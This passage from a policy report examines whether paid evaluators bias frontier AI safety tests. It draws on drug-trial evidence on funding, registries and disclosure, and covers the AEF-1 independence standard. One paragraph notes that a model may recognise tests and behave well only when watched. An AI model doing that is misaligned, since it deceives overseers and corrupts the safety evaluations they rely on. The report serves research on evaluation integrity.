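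Even many harsh reports by paid evaluators would not show whether payment has biased test results, because nobody knows how many other bad results were softened or withheld.

### What happens after a bad finding

A developer has less reason to influence a test if it can safely ignore the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, suggests that developers often can. Its researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning they might point to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

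The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 (86 per cent) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. They traced 40 of the 211 adverse findings into government policy, and only one led to binding action.

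The 86 per cent figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because a developer that corrects a fault without disclosing it counts as not having responded. Some developers may avoid describing a correction because the description would help attackers, but outsiders can't credit a company for corrections they can't see.

The Belfer Center figures do not separate paid from unpaid tests, so they are not evidence for or against funding bias, but they are relevant to the motive for it. If a bad finding rarely does more than embarrass a developer, the developer has little to gain from pressing an evaluator to soften it. The motive would grow if regulators began to block releases because of such findings, and evidence of little bias in 2026 would then be a poor guide to later years.

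### How far the drug evidence carries over

Lundh's ratio can't be applied directly to AI tests, because some differences between models and drugs make bias easier to detect and others make it harder.

Retesting a released model is much cheaper than retesting a drug. A late-stage drug trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, while a small research group can send a public model the same thousand prompts that a paid evaluator used. Researchers can also give two evaluators identical copies of a model. If the evaluators disagree, the cause must be chance or something they did differently, such as their tools, scoring or judgement. By contrast, two honest drug trials can disagree because one happened to recruit sicker patients.

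This advantage disappears if the model has changed. Suppose a paid evaluator reports that attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time, and a retest after release finds 6 per cent. The first evaluator may have been lenient, or the developer may have altered the model in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies often update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them. Developers could largely solve this problem by keeping the tested version available to other researchers, though they have good reason to restrict access to versions without safeguards.

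Retesting also can't correct an error that every evaluator shares. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would produce the same reassuring result for a paid evaluator, an unpaid one and a government institute. Their agreement would suggest that payment had not biased the result, but the result could still be wrong.

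The direction of any bias is also harder to predict than in medicine, because developers want high scores for general ability but low scores for dangerous abilities. If payment raised scores for general ability by 5 points and lowered scores for dangerous abilities by 5 points, a study that averaged the two would find no effect. Researchers would have to decide which result the developer would prefer on each test before seeing who paid. That could be difficult for tests of hacking, since hacking skills can both impress customers and trigger costly safeguards.

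### How a study could measure the effect

The simplest study would sort published evaluations by who paid for them and compare how often each group reported something unfavourable. Reviewers would judge the reports without knowing who did the evaluation or who funded it, much as physicians judged antipsychotic trials with the drugs' names masked. They would judge the measurements separately from the conclusions, because an evaluator can report a worrying figure accurately and then explain it away.

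Such a study would need more evaluations than one might expect. Assuming half of unpaid evaluations are unfavourable, the table shows how many evaluations each group would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

| Unfavourable, unpaid | Unfavourable, paid | Evaluations needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 93 |
| 50% | 36.5% (the same relative gap as in Lundh's drug trials) | About 210 |
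| 50% | 40% | 388 |

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* includes only about 166 evaluations by outside organisations. Even if they were split equally between paid and unpaid, each group would have 83, too few to reliably detect the largest of these differences. If 40 were paid and 126 unpaid, the chance of detecting it would fall to about 60 per cent. The actual chance would be lower still, because a few evaluators appear repeatedly in the sample, and reports by the same evaluator are likely to be similar. The Belfer Center's 449 reports would be a larger starting sample if enough of the evaluators had been paid and would disclose it.

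Even with a bigger sample, the groups would not be comparable. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR labels its reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships and its work on DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. If the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked more dangerous, the cause might be the models themselves, the lack of a partnership, or METR's more limited access. Government tests raise a similar problem, because government institutes may have different expertise and choose which models to examine.

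Random assignment would deal with this. Two qualified evaluators could test the same version of a model with the same access and budget, and a coin toss could decide which one the developer paid and which one an unconnected funder paid. Suppose that for 25 per cent of models only the evaluator with outside funding reported an unfavourable result, and for 5 per cent only the evaluator paid by the developer did. The study would then need about 57 models, or 114 evaluations, compared with 186 evaluations for the simpler design. It would probably still underestimate the effect of an ordinary commercial relationship, because evaluators would know that researchers were watching and a single fee offers no prospect of repeat business.

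Researchers could start with a smaller experiment that needs no developer's cooperation. They could ask a few hundred experienced testers to score the same ambiguous answers from a public model, including partial refusals. They would tell a random half of the testers that the model's developer was paying for the work, and the other half that a neutral body was paying. A difference in scores between the two groups would be direct evidence that payment affects judgement. If there were no difference, payment could still affect which tests evaluators run and which results they publish.

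## Do preregistration and public registries work?

Researchers have less room to pick a convenient result if they make commitments before seeing any results. Medicine has three tools for this, which people often group together as "registration". A dated plan lets readers compare what the researchers meant to measure with what they reported. Outsiders can use a public registry entry to learn that a study exists and ask what became of it. A duty to report requires the sponsor to publish the results, whatever they are. A study can have one of these without the others. A researcher may write a careful plan but keep it private, or list a trial publicly but describe its endpoint so vaguely that almost any result would fit.

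The push for registries followed scandals over hidden results. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over the suppression of trial results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*). The United States already had a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, but many sponsors ignored it. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes several leading journals, began refusing to publish new trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 then made registration legally mandatory for many drug and device trials. It also required sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. The detailed rule on which trials the law covered did not take effect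 until 2017.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The most striking evidence for registration comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8 per cent) did. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

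Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. Without registration, the researchers could have presented one of those benefits as the main finding, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. The share of trials that used a placebo barely changed (60 per cent before, 64 per cent after). Of the 25 later trials, 23 had some industry funding or free drugs, but that should have raised the success rate. Only four of the later trials used a surrogate, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, as their primary outcome, compared with 16 of the earlier ones. This shift seems a more plausible explanation, but the success rate fell just as steeply among trials that counted deaths or illnesses, from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

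Even so, Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study can't show that registration caused the fall. All the unregistered trials were published before 2000 and all the registered ones after, so anything else that changed around then could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Another problem is that researchers probably registered many of the later trials after they had started, since 18 of the 25 received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public.

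The trials were also mainly publicly funded. They are evidence of what researchers do when they can choose among outcomes, and Kaplan and Irvin warn that the conclusions may not apply to company-sponsored trials. The nearest evidence for companies is Turner's 2022 follow-up on antidepressants, which found that selective reporting fell after the new rules, though other factors may also have contributed.

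### Registered reports in psychology

A registered report is a study whose plan a journal has reviewed and accepted before anyone collects the data. The journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that contained the phrase "test the hypothesis". *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first hypothesis tested was supported in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

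Researchers chose their own format, so the gap may partly reflect who chooses registered reports and for what kinds of study. Many early registered reports were attempts to repeat other people's findings, which may fail more often than tests of a team's own ideas. The format also combines a dated plan with a promise of publication, and Scheel's comparison can't show which matters more.

Van den Akker and colleagues studied preregistration without that promise by matching 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 unregistered studies on related topics from the same years. The average proportion of positive results was 69 per cent in the preregistered studies and 68 per cent in the others. The preregistered studies were better planned, however. Their median sample was 216 people, against 116 in the unregistered studies, and 55 per cent had calculated how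 large a sample they needed, against 23 per cent of the unregistered studies.

The method may have hidden a real difference. The researchers counted results that matched a planned hypothesis in the preregistered studies, but nearly every result in the others, including minor ones that the original researchers had less reason to manipulate. Researchers also choose whether to preregister. But if the finding is roughly right, much of the gap that Scheel found may come from the journals' promise to publish. An AI evaluator's dated plan would then be more useful if the developer agreed, before the test, to let the results be published.

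### Plans that nobody checked

A registered plan restrains researchers only if someone compares it with the published article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They checked each article for the outcomes that the researchers had named before the trial began, using the protocol if it was public and the registry entry if it wasn't. They didn't count changes against a trial if the researchers declared them in the article.

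Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also included an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58.

| Journal | Trials checked | Trials needing a correction letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
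| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that asks researchers to declare changed outcomes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it had never required authors to comply. It also said that readers could compare the documents themselves, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* both cited a lack of space, which is hard to reconcile with all the outcomes that researchers had added.

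The editors made a better argument when they said that registry entries are often vague or out of date. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues themselves found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol. Editors at *Annals* also wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", because a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one. That is a good reason to allow changes, which CONSORT already does, but not to leave them undeclared. Goldacre's team declared the two outcomes it added to its own study after writing the protocol.

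The count shows that a public plan and a journal's endorsement of a guideline were together not enough to get researchers to declare changes. The team did not judge motives or harm, so the count doesn't show how many changes misled anyone. Some of the missing secondary outcomes were surely trivial.

### Late and missing results

Trial sponsors have also often reported results late or not at all. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results for 63.8 per cent of these trials, including 40.9 per cent on time. The on-time rate had stopped improving in mid-2018.

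After adjustment for other features of the trials, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times higher than those of universities and hospitals. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4 per cent reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, which suggests that disorganisation caused much of the failure. But overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported.

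The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion, but they found no public record of fines or any other enforcement action under the 2017 rule. The agency told them it preferred voluntary compliance. Campaigners later petitioned the FDA, which agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but declined to impose the fines they asked for, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

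The FDA has since become somewhat more active. In March 2026 it reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to report results. Its own analysis found that 29.6 per cent of eligible studies had no submitted results (Clinical Leader, 2026, *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results*). That is lower than the 36 per cent that DeVito's team found in 2019, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of trial. By that spring the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

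Even a poorly enforced law may be better than none. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90 per cent of the completed trials these universities had listed on the registry had no results there. US law covered almost none of those trials. The universities may have published results elsewhere, so the comparison could exaggerate the law's effect. The journals' rule also works less well where no law supports it. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* cites a survey of trials published in 2016 and 2017, in which 43 to 55 per cent of those in surgery, psychology, rehabilitation and nutrition were unregistered.

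None of these studies tests what regular fines would do, because the FDA has not tried them. But suppose that 100 trials split evenly between success and failure, and sponsors hide only failures. If 36 results are missing, 78 per cent of the visible trials will be successes. If enforcement cuts the missing results to ten, the figure falls to 56 per cent, close to the true 50 per cent. Without enforcement, a careful reviewer can still use the registry to see that 36 results are missing, but a doctor who reads only the published articles will not know.

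### What an entry for an AI test would hold

A network of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union already recommends part of a dated plan in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run a test. If they then adjust the prompts or the scoring, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This is good practice, but if only the evaluator holds the log, outsiders can't verify when it was written.

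A registry entry would make the main choices public or at least record when they were made. The example below is for an imaginary test of whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping with biological weapons.

| Item | Example of an entry | Public from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release candidate 3, with and without its biological filters | Sealed until release if the name is secret |
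| Access | 14 days; the model's raw reasoning visible; no extra training | Yes |
| Elicitation budget | 20 attempts per request; 200 hours of specialists' time | Yes |
| Endpoint | Share of 300 requests that get usable help at least once; partial help after a refusal counts | Yes, but not the requests |
| Threshold | Above 5 per cent, the evaluator will call the safeguards inadequate | Yes |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 300 requests or 14 days, and report however many are complete | Yes |

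Each item in the entry removes a choice that someone could otherwise make after seeing the scores. The evaluator could not switch from 20 attempts to one after finding that the single-attempt figure looked better. A developer that supplied a different version on the tenth day would leave a visible amendment. The threshold constrains only the evaluator's verdict. The developer would still decide how to respond, but it could add a line stating what it would do if the model failed.

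Registering a weak test doesn't make it stronger. The makers of antipsychotics could have registered doses that put their rivals' drugs at a disadvantage and then followed the plan exactly. An AI evaluator could register a plan to try each request only once and finish testing in an afternoon. But registration would let critics object before there was a result to defend. It would be better still if a second evaluator reviewed the plan and the developer agreed, before testing began, to publish the outcome. That arrangement would be close to a registered report.

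Human uplift studies would need the least adjustment to fit a medical-style registry. They measure how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task compared with an alternative such as internet search, and researchers often assign participants to one or the other at random. Recruiting people takes weeks, so a team can't quietly repeat the study until it gets the result it wants.

### Sealing a dangerous or secret plan

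Some test plans should stay secret, because they contain dangerous requests or questions that the developer could train its model to answer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, because without it outsiders can't fully trust the evaluators' independence or results.

A cryptographic hash would let an evaluator prove when it wrote a plan without showing the plan to anyone. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different string, and recovering the file from the string is not practical. The evaluator adds a long random number to its plan so that nobody can find the contents by guessing, then posts the string in the registry, which records the date. When the evaluator later publishes the file, anyone can run the same function and check that the strings match. If the file is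 too dangerous to publish, a trusted body such as a government institute can do the check and announce the result.

A matching string proves that the plan existed on that date, but not that it was the only one. An evaluator could deposit 20 sealed plans, each naming a different endpoint, and open the one that best suited the scores. The registry would therefore have to tie every sealed file to a numbered public entry, allow one plan per test, and set a date by which the evaluator must open the file or submit it for inspection. It should list as overdue any file that nobody has opened by then.

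Existing advice partly settles who may see which information. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the same government network, the AAIMES Network, distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need full details of a weakness to repair it. The public should still get a general description of the data and methods. That division would suit a registry, except that the developer should not see the sealed requests until the test is over.

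### Cheap rehearsals, open-ended attacks and changing models

Preregistration works in drug trials partly because trials are slow and expensive, which makes it impractical to run one, look at the result and then write a plan to match. An AI test may take an hour, so an evaluator with access to the model could run it first and register the plan afterwards.

An evaluator can mislead readers just by repeating a test and reporting only the best result. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 3 per cent of the time, and the evaluator will call the model safe if no more than one attack in a batch of 100 succeeds. The model has about a 19 per cent chance of passing on one batch. If the evaluator runs five batches, the chance that the model passes at least one is about 66 per cent. The evaluator could then register a plan for a single batch and publish one that passed.

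Selecting requests at random would prevent an evaluator from registering a sample it already knows to be favorable. The evaluator could deposit a sealed pool of 3,000 requests and use a public random number, drawn the next day, to select the 100 it must run. It could still try several test designs beforehand and register the one that gives the mildest results. For unreleased models, the best protection against this is to deposit the plan before the developer grants access, since an outside evaluator can't run trials on a model it doesn't have. The developer can run as many trials as it likes, which is another reason to keep the requests sealed from it. For models that anyone can download, readers would have to rely on the evaluator's word about earlier runs.

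Red teaming is harder to preregister because its purpose is to find attacks that nobody thought of, and listing every prompt in advance would defeat that purpose. But the evaluator can register how many people will attack the model, for how long, and what will count as a success, and promise to report every type of attack that worked. It can then register a second, fixed test of those attacks before trying them on new requests.

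The second test matters because exploration can exaggerate danger as well as miss it. Suppose a team tries 50 kinds of attack on 20 requests each, and every kind has a true success rate of 10 per cent. There is about an 89 per cent chance that the best of them will appear to work at least 25 per cent of the time. A fresh run of that attack would usually give a lower figure. The team should still tell the developer as soon as it finds that an attack works at all, without waiting for the second test.

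Models also change while evaluators are testing them, as GPT-6.2 Astra did during SecureBio's work. A registry that required a new plan for each version would be out of date within days. It could instead keep dated amendments, as ClinicalTrials.gov does. Goldacre's team used that archive to recover the outcomes researchers had originally named. The plan could also include a short set of automated tests that the evaluator runs on every version it receives, ending with the version the developer intends to release.

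A developer could also publish hashes of the model file that the evaluator tested and of the released version. Matching hashes would show that the underlying model is the same without revealing anything about it. They would not cover the filters and instructions that surround the model, so the entry would have to describe those separately.

### Who would hold the registry and enforce it

A developer should not hold the registry, since it has the most to gain if entries go missing. Evaluators' own websites would be better than nothing, but readers would have to search dozens of them and could not be sure that old pages were unaltered. An industry body could start quickly, but its members would be writing the rules for their own tests. In the United States, the National Library of Medicine runs the drug trial registry and the FDA enforces the law. A similar split would suit AI, with a public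 library, university or standards body keeping the entries and a regulator dealing with overdue ones. Government institutes that test models would also have to register their tests.

The AAIMES Network suggests that impartial outside bodies, including its own members, are well suited to holding secret test sets. These bodies could also hold sealed plans. But if evaluators register hashes of their plans, the registry needs to store only the hashes, and evaluators can keep the files on their own secure machines.

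The rules should state exactly which tests they cover. Disagreement about which studies were covered weakened the US drug law for its first ten years, until the 2017 rule tied coverage to information in the registry. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that there is no legal duty to report for most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov. An AI registry could similarly leave out the thousands of routine checks that developers run during training. It should include every commissioned evaluation and any other test that a developer cites as a reason to release a model. Readers could then see, for example, that a developer had commissioned six tests and cited four.

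A year is also too long to wait for results, because a model may be obsolete by then. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after first getting access. A reasonable deadline might be the day of release, or 60 days after the test ends if the developer doesn't release the model. Evaluators could meet a deadline only if their contracts allowed it. A developer with a veto like the one in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts would have to give up that veto for at least the score and the verdict.

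Until a law exists, pressure to comply would have to come from elsewhere. Developers could refuse to cite unregistered tests in system cards, much as journals refuse unregistered trials, but journals have enforced their rule unevenly and have less at stake than developers do. Public embarrassment is easier to arrange. Because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that tracks overdue drug trials and ranks their sponsors. A program could do the same for AI tests if every entry had a deadline and a named organisation responsible for meeting it.

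## Do disclosure and rules against ties make results more reliable?

A registered plan limits what evaluators can do with their results, but it doesn't change whom they depend on for money or work. Two common ways to deal with such ties are disclosure and independence rules. Disclosure tells readers about the tie but leaves it in place. An independence rule requires the evaluator to give up the tie, or keeps the people who have it out of the work. Disclosure is more common, probably because it takes little effort and nobody has to give anything up.

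### How advisers and readers respond to disclosure

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran an experiment in which people guessed the value of jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and advisers who could examine it closely suggested a value to them. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the guess was high. The researchers told some guessers that their adviser gained from high guesses.

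| What the adviser gained from | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guesses, and the guesser didn't know | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guesses, and the guesser knew | About $24 | About $18 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the conflict. The guessers discounted the advice, but too little to cancel the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off and their advisers better off. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more to make up for the discounting they expect. Advisers may also feel that guessers who know about the conflict have had fair warning, and so have fewer scruples about exaggerating.

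The advisers were playing a short game and had no reputation to protect. An AI evaluator publishes its methods and faces the same readers again, so it has more to lose by exaggerating. A measured refusal rate is also harder to distort than a guess about coins. But a verdict such as "the safeguards are adequate" is much closer to the advisers' suggestions, and an evaluator that has already disclosed its fee might feel freer to be generous.

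The advisers also could not avoid their conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and found that disclosure made them more likely to turn it down. An evaluator that has to publish its fees may likewise turn some of them down. Disclosure could therefore reduce the number of conflicts even if readers never look at it.

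In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how disclosure affects readers. They sent American doctors summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs, randomly varying how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder. The 269 doctors who replied could tell the rigorous trials from the weak ones. But they rated a trial as less rigorous if the summary named a company than if it named no funder (odds ratio 0.63), and they were less willing to prescribe the drug (0.68). The difference in willingness to prescribe was larger between company-funded and NIH-funded trials (0.52).

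The doctors thus discounted company-funded trials, as Lundh's review would justify, but they discounted rigorous trials about as much as weak ones. Some discount is reasonable even for a rigorous trial, since it can still have a weak comparator, but companies gained little trust by funding excellent trials.

Telling peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not clearly change how they rated papers in a randomised trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) gave some reviewers the authors' disclosures and withheld them from others, across nearly 1,500 submitted papers. Both groups rated the papers' quality at about 2.7 out of 5 on average, and disclosure had no clear effect even on ratings of papers whose authors had declared a conflict.

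The two results may differ because the doctors had only a short summary, while the reviewers had the whole paper. The reviewers may have decided that they could judge the paper well enough from its methods, or they may not have known how much to adjust for a conflict. Someone reading two paragraphs about an outside test in a system card is more like Kesselheim's doctors. That reader might well react to a line about funding, but would have little other information to help them decide how strongly to react.

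Suppose 100 paid evaluations reach reassuring conclusions, but 20 of them are more reassuring than the evidence justifies. If all 100 disclose the fee with the same sentence, a reader who ignores the disclosure will be misled by 20 reports, and a reader who dismisses every paid report will reject 80 sound ones. Readers would need more detail to tell which reports are sound.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a more useful form of disclosure, in which researchers record who had authority over the design, analysis and publication, and list both money and support in kind, including free access to a company's models. It also recommends that they flag any support from the company whose product they are testing, and use the disclosure forms that medical journals use. Readers could then tell whether a developer only paid a fee or also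 approved the test plan. OpenAI would first have to change the contract language in its 2025 excerpts, which makes the terms of the agreement confidential.

Two recent proposals rely partly on disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that embedded evaluators could be required to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as audit firms do, so that possible sources of bias are easier to see and manage. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says evaluators can manage financial conflicts through disclosure and recusal (keeping people with a conflict out of the work). It considers political and ideological conflicts harder to manage, and calls for research on how conflicts affect AI evaluators' judgement. The experiments on disclosure suggest that managing financial conflicts would depend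 mostly on recusal.

### A stricter rule at one journal

In July 2005 the medical journal *JAMA* went beyond disclosure by requiring an independent academic statistician to analyse the data from any company-funded trial that only the company's own statisticians had analysed, before it would publish the trial. *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement for Independent Statistical Analysis* (Wager et al., 2010) compares the randomised trials published in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the three years before and after the change. The number of industry-funded trials fell at *JAMA*, with no matching fall at the other two journals, which had no such rule.

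Companies may have sent their trials to other journals to hide weak analyses, to avoid the cost and delay of a second analysis, or because they resented the implication that their statisticians were dishonest. *JAMA*'s editors may also have become more selective. The study counted trials but did not check their results, so it can't show whether the company trials that *JAMA* did publish were more reliable than before. If the trials sent elsewhere were published unchanged, the medical literature as a whole became little more reliable.

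Journals had more success with trial registration, which several leading ones began to require together. A company could avoid *JAMA*'s statistical rule by choosing another famous journal, but it had fewer places to publish an unregistered trial.

A version of *JAMA*'s rule would be fairly easy to apply to AI tests. The evaluator could save the model's answers, and a second organisation with no tie to the developer could score them again without knowing the first scores. This would expose lenient scoring, but not insufficient testing time or poor elicitation. If only a few evaluators insisted on a second scoring, a developer could avoid it by hiring a different evaluator.

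There is some evidence that rules against ties can change professional decisions. Ian Larkin and colleagues studied 19 American academic medical centres that restricted visits and gifts from drug salespeople (*Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, 2017). Compared with similar doctors elsewhere, the centres' doctors reduced the share of their prescriptions that went to promoted drugs by about 1.7 percentage points, from an average of about 19 per cent. That is a drop of roughly one promoted prescription in 11. The centres chose to adopt the rules, so other changes there may have contributed. Prescribing also differs from testing AI models, though both leave professionals a lot of discretion.

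### The AEF-1 standard

AI evaluators have written their own independence standard. The AI Evaluator Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard comes with a checklist and applies to each evaluation separately, so an organisation could meet it in one project but not in the next.

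Under clause 2.2, the developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. This rules out a test by a subsidiary, but it is less clear how it applies to a small firm that gets most of its income from one developer. The developer may never give that firm an order, yet the firm would find it hard to survive without the developer's business.

Clause 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations and to follow it. Transluce wrote its policy to meet this clause. Besides limiting shareholdings, the policy requires staff to report possible conflicts. Transluce can then take them off the project or give their work extra scrutiny. The policy covers board members and some contractors as well as employees.

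Clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly. It must disclose, for example, any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and whether anyone on the evaluation team currently works for the developer or a direct competitor.

AEF-1 also sets working conditions for evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists them as sufficient technical access, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and freedom to decide the scope, methods and presentation of results. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally should be able to examine its internal workings.

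AEF-1 has had some early use. The AI Evaluator Forum cites SecureBio's published principles, a Transluce evaluation on mental health, and METR's Frontier Risk Report from May 2026. METR also filled in the checklist for its November assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. These three evaluators are a small sample of the field. Nobody appears to have tested whether evaluations that meet the standard produce different results from those that don't.

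Adan and colleagues point out that any such standard is limited because it presupposes an evaluator with adequate access already. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In one of the joint exercises, in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. Across the African projects, evaluators that designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it never achieved more than partial independence.

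Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but they treat free computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. An evaluator could meet every ownership and employment requirement in AEF-1 and still have to stop work if a developer cancelled its credits.

### The forum's letter and OpenAI's terms

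The forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 set a higher standard for embedded evaluators. It now has more than 200 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations, all signing in a personal capacity. Besides its limits on ownership, business ties and payment, the letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and access equivalent to that of a developer's own highly privileged staff. Developers would have only a limited time to request redactions, and could do so only to protect certain interests, such as security and intellectual property. Evaluators would be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers.

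The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that evaluators can count on after unflattering findings. AEF-1's checklist is mostly a record of one evaluation, so it can do little to protect the evaluator from retaliation afterwards.

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture seems unlikely to meet the letter's condition of having no other significant business with the developer, because the two companies work together so closely.

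OpenAI's terms meet the letter's condition on payment, but they give Transluce less access than the letter calls for and bar it from publishing results on internal-only models. The letter would let OpenAI redact sensitive details of such results but not suppress all of them. Transluce's chief executive and its head of governance signed the letter less than two months before Transluce accepted these terms. Accepting them was probably a sensible compromise for a six-week pilot, and Transluce was open about the shortfall. The compromise also suggests that even a leading evaluator has little bargaining power.

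OpenAI's protocols for the embedded programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are fixed times during which someone can't move between two roles. Similarly, American law generally bars a firm from auditing a company's finances if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

The effect of a cooling-off period depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. If the developer would hold a job open for a year, the evaluator's employee still has a reason to please it. If it needs someone now, as fast-growing AI companies often do, even a six-month wait may be enough to remove the temptation. A rule that covered only permanent jobs would still allow consulting work, which can pay just as well.

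A disclosure made only to OpenAI would help OpenAI manage its own risks, but readers of the final report would learn nothing from it. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts of interest. It has an obvious reason to look for people whose ties to rivals might lead them to leak its secrets, but less reason to turn away someone hoping for a job at OpenAI. Transluce therefore needs to do its own screening too.

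### Objections to AEF-1

In an article published on 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman looked for ties that an evaluator could have and still pass the AEF-1 checklist. Bak-Coleman also complained that the standard ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest and runs to about 19 pages, while the equivalent policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about one. Around a third of AEF-1's 39 references are to its authors' own work. Ignoring medical experience is the more serious problem, because journals and medical societies had already dealt with several of the gaps in the standard.

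| Tie | What AEF-1 covers | What Bak-Coleman says it misses | A stricter approach elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers | The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months |
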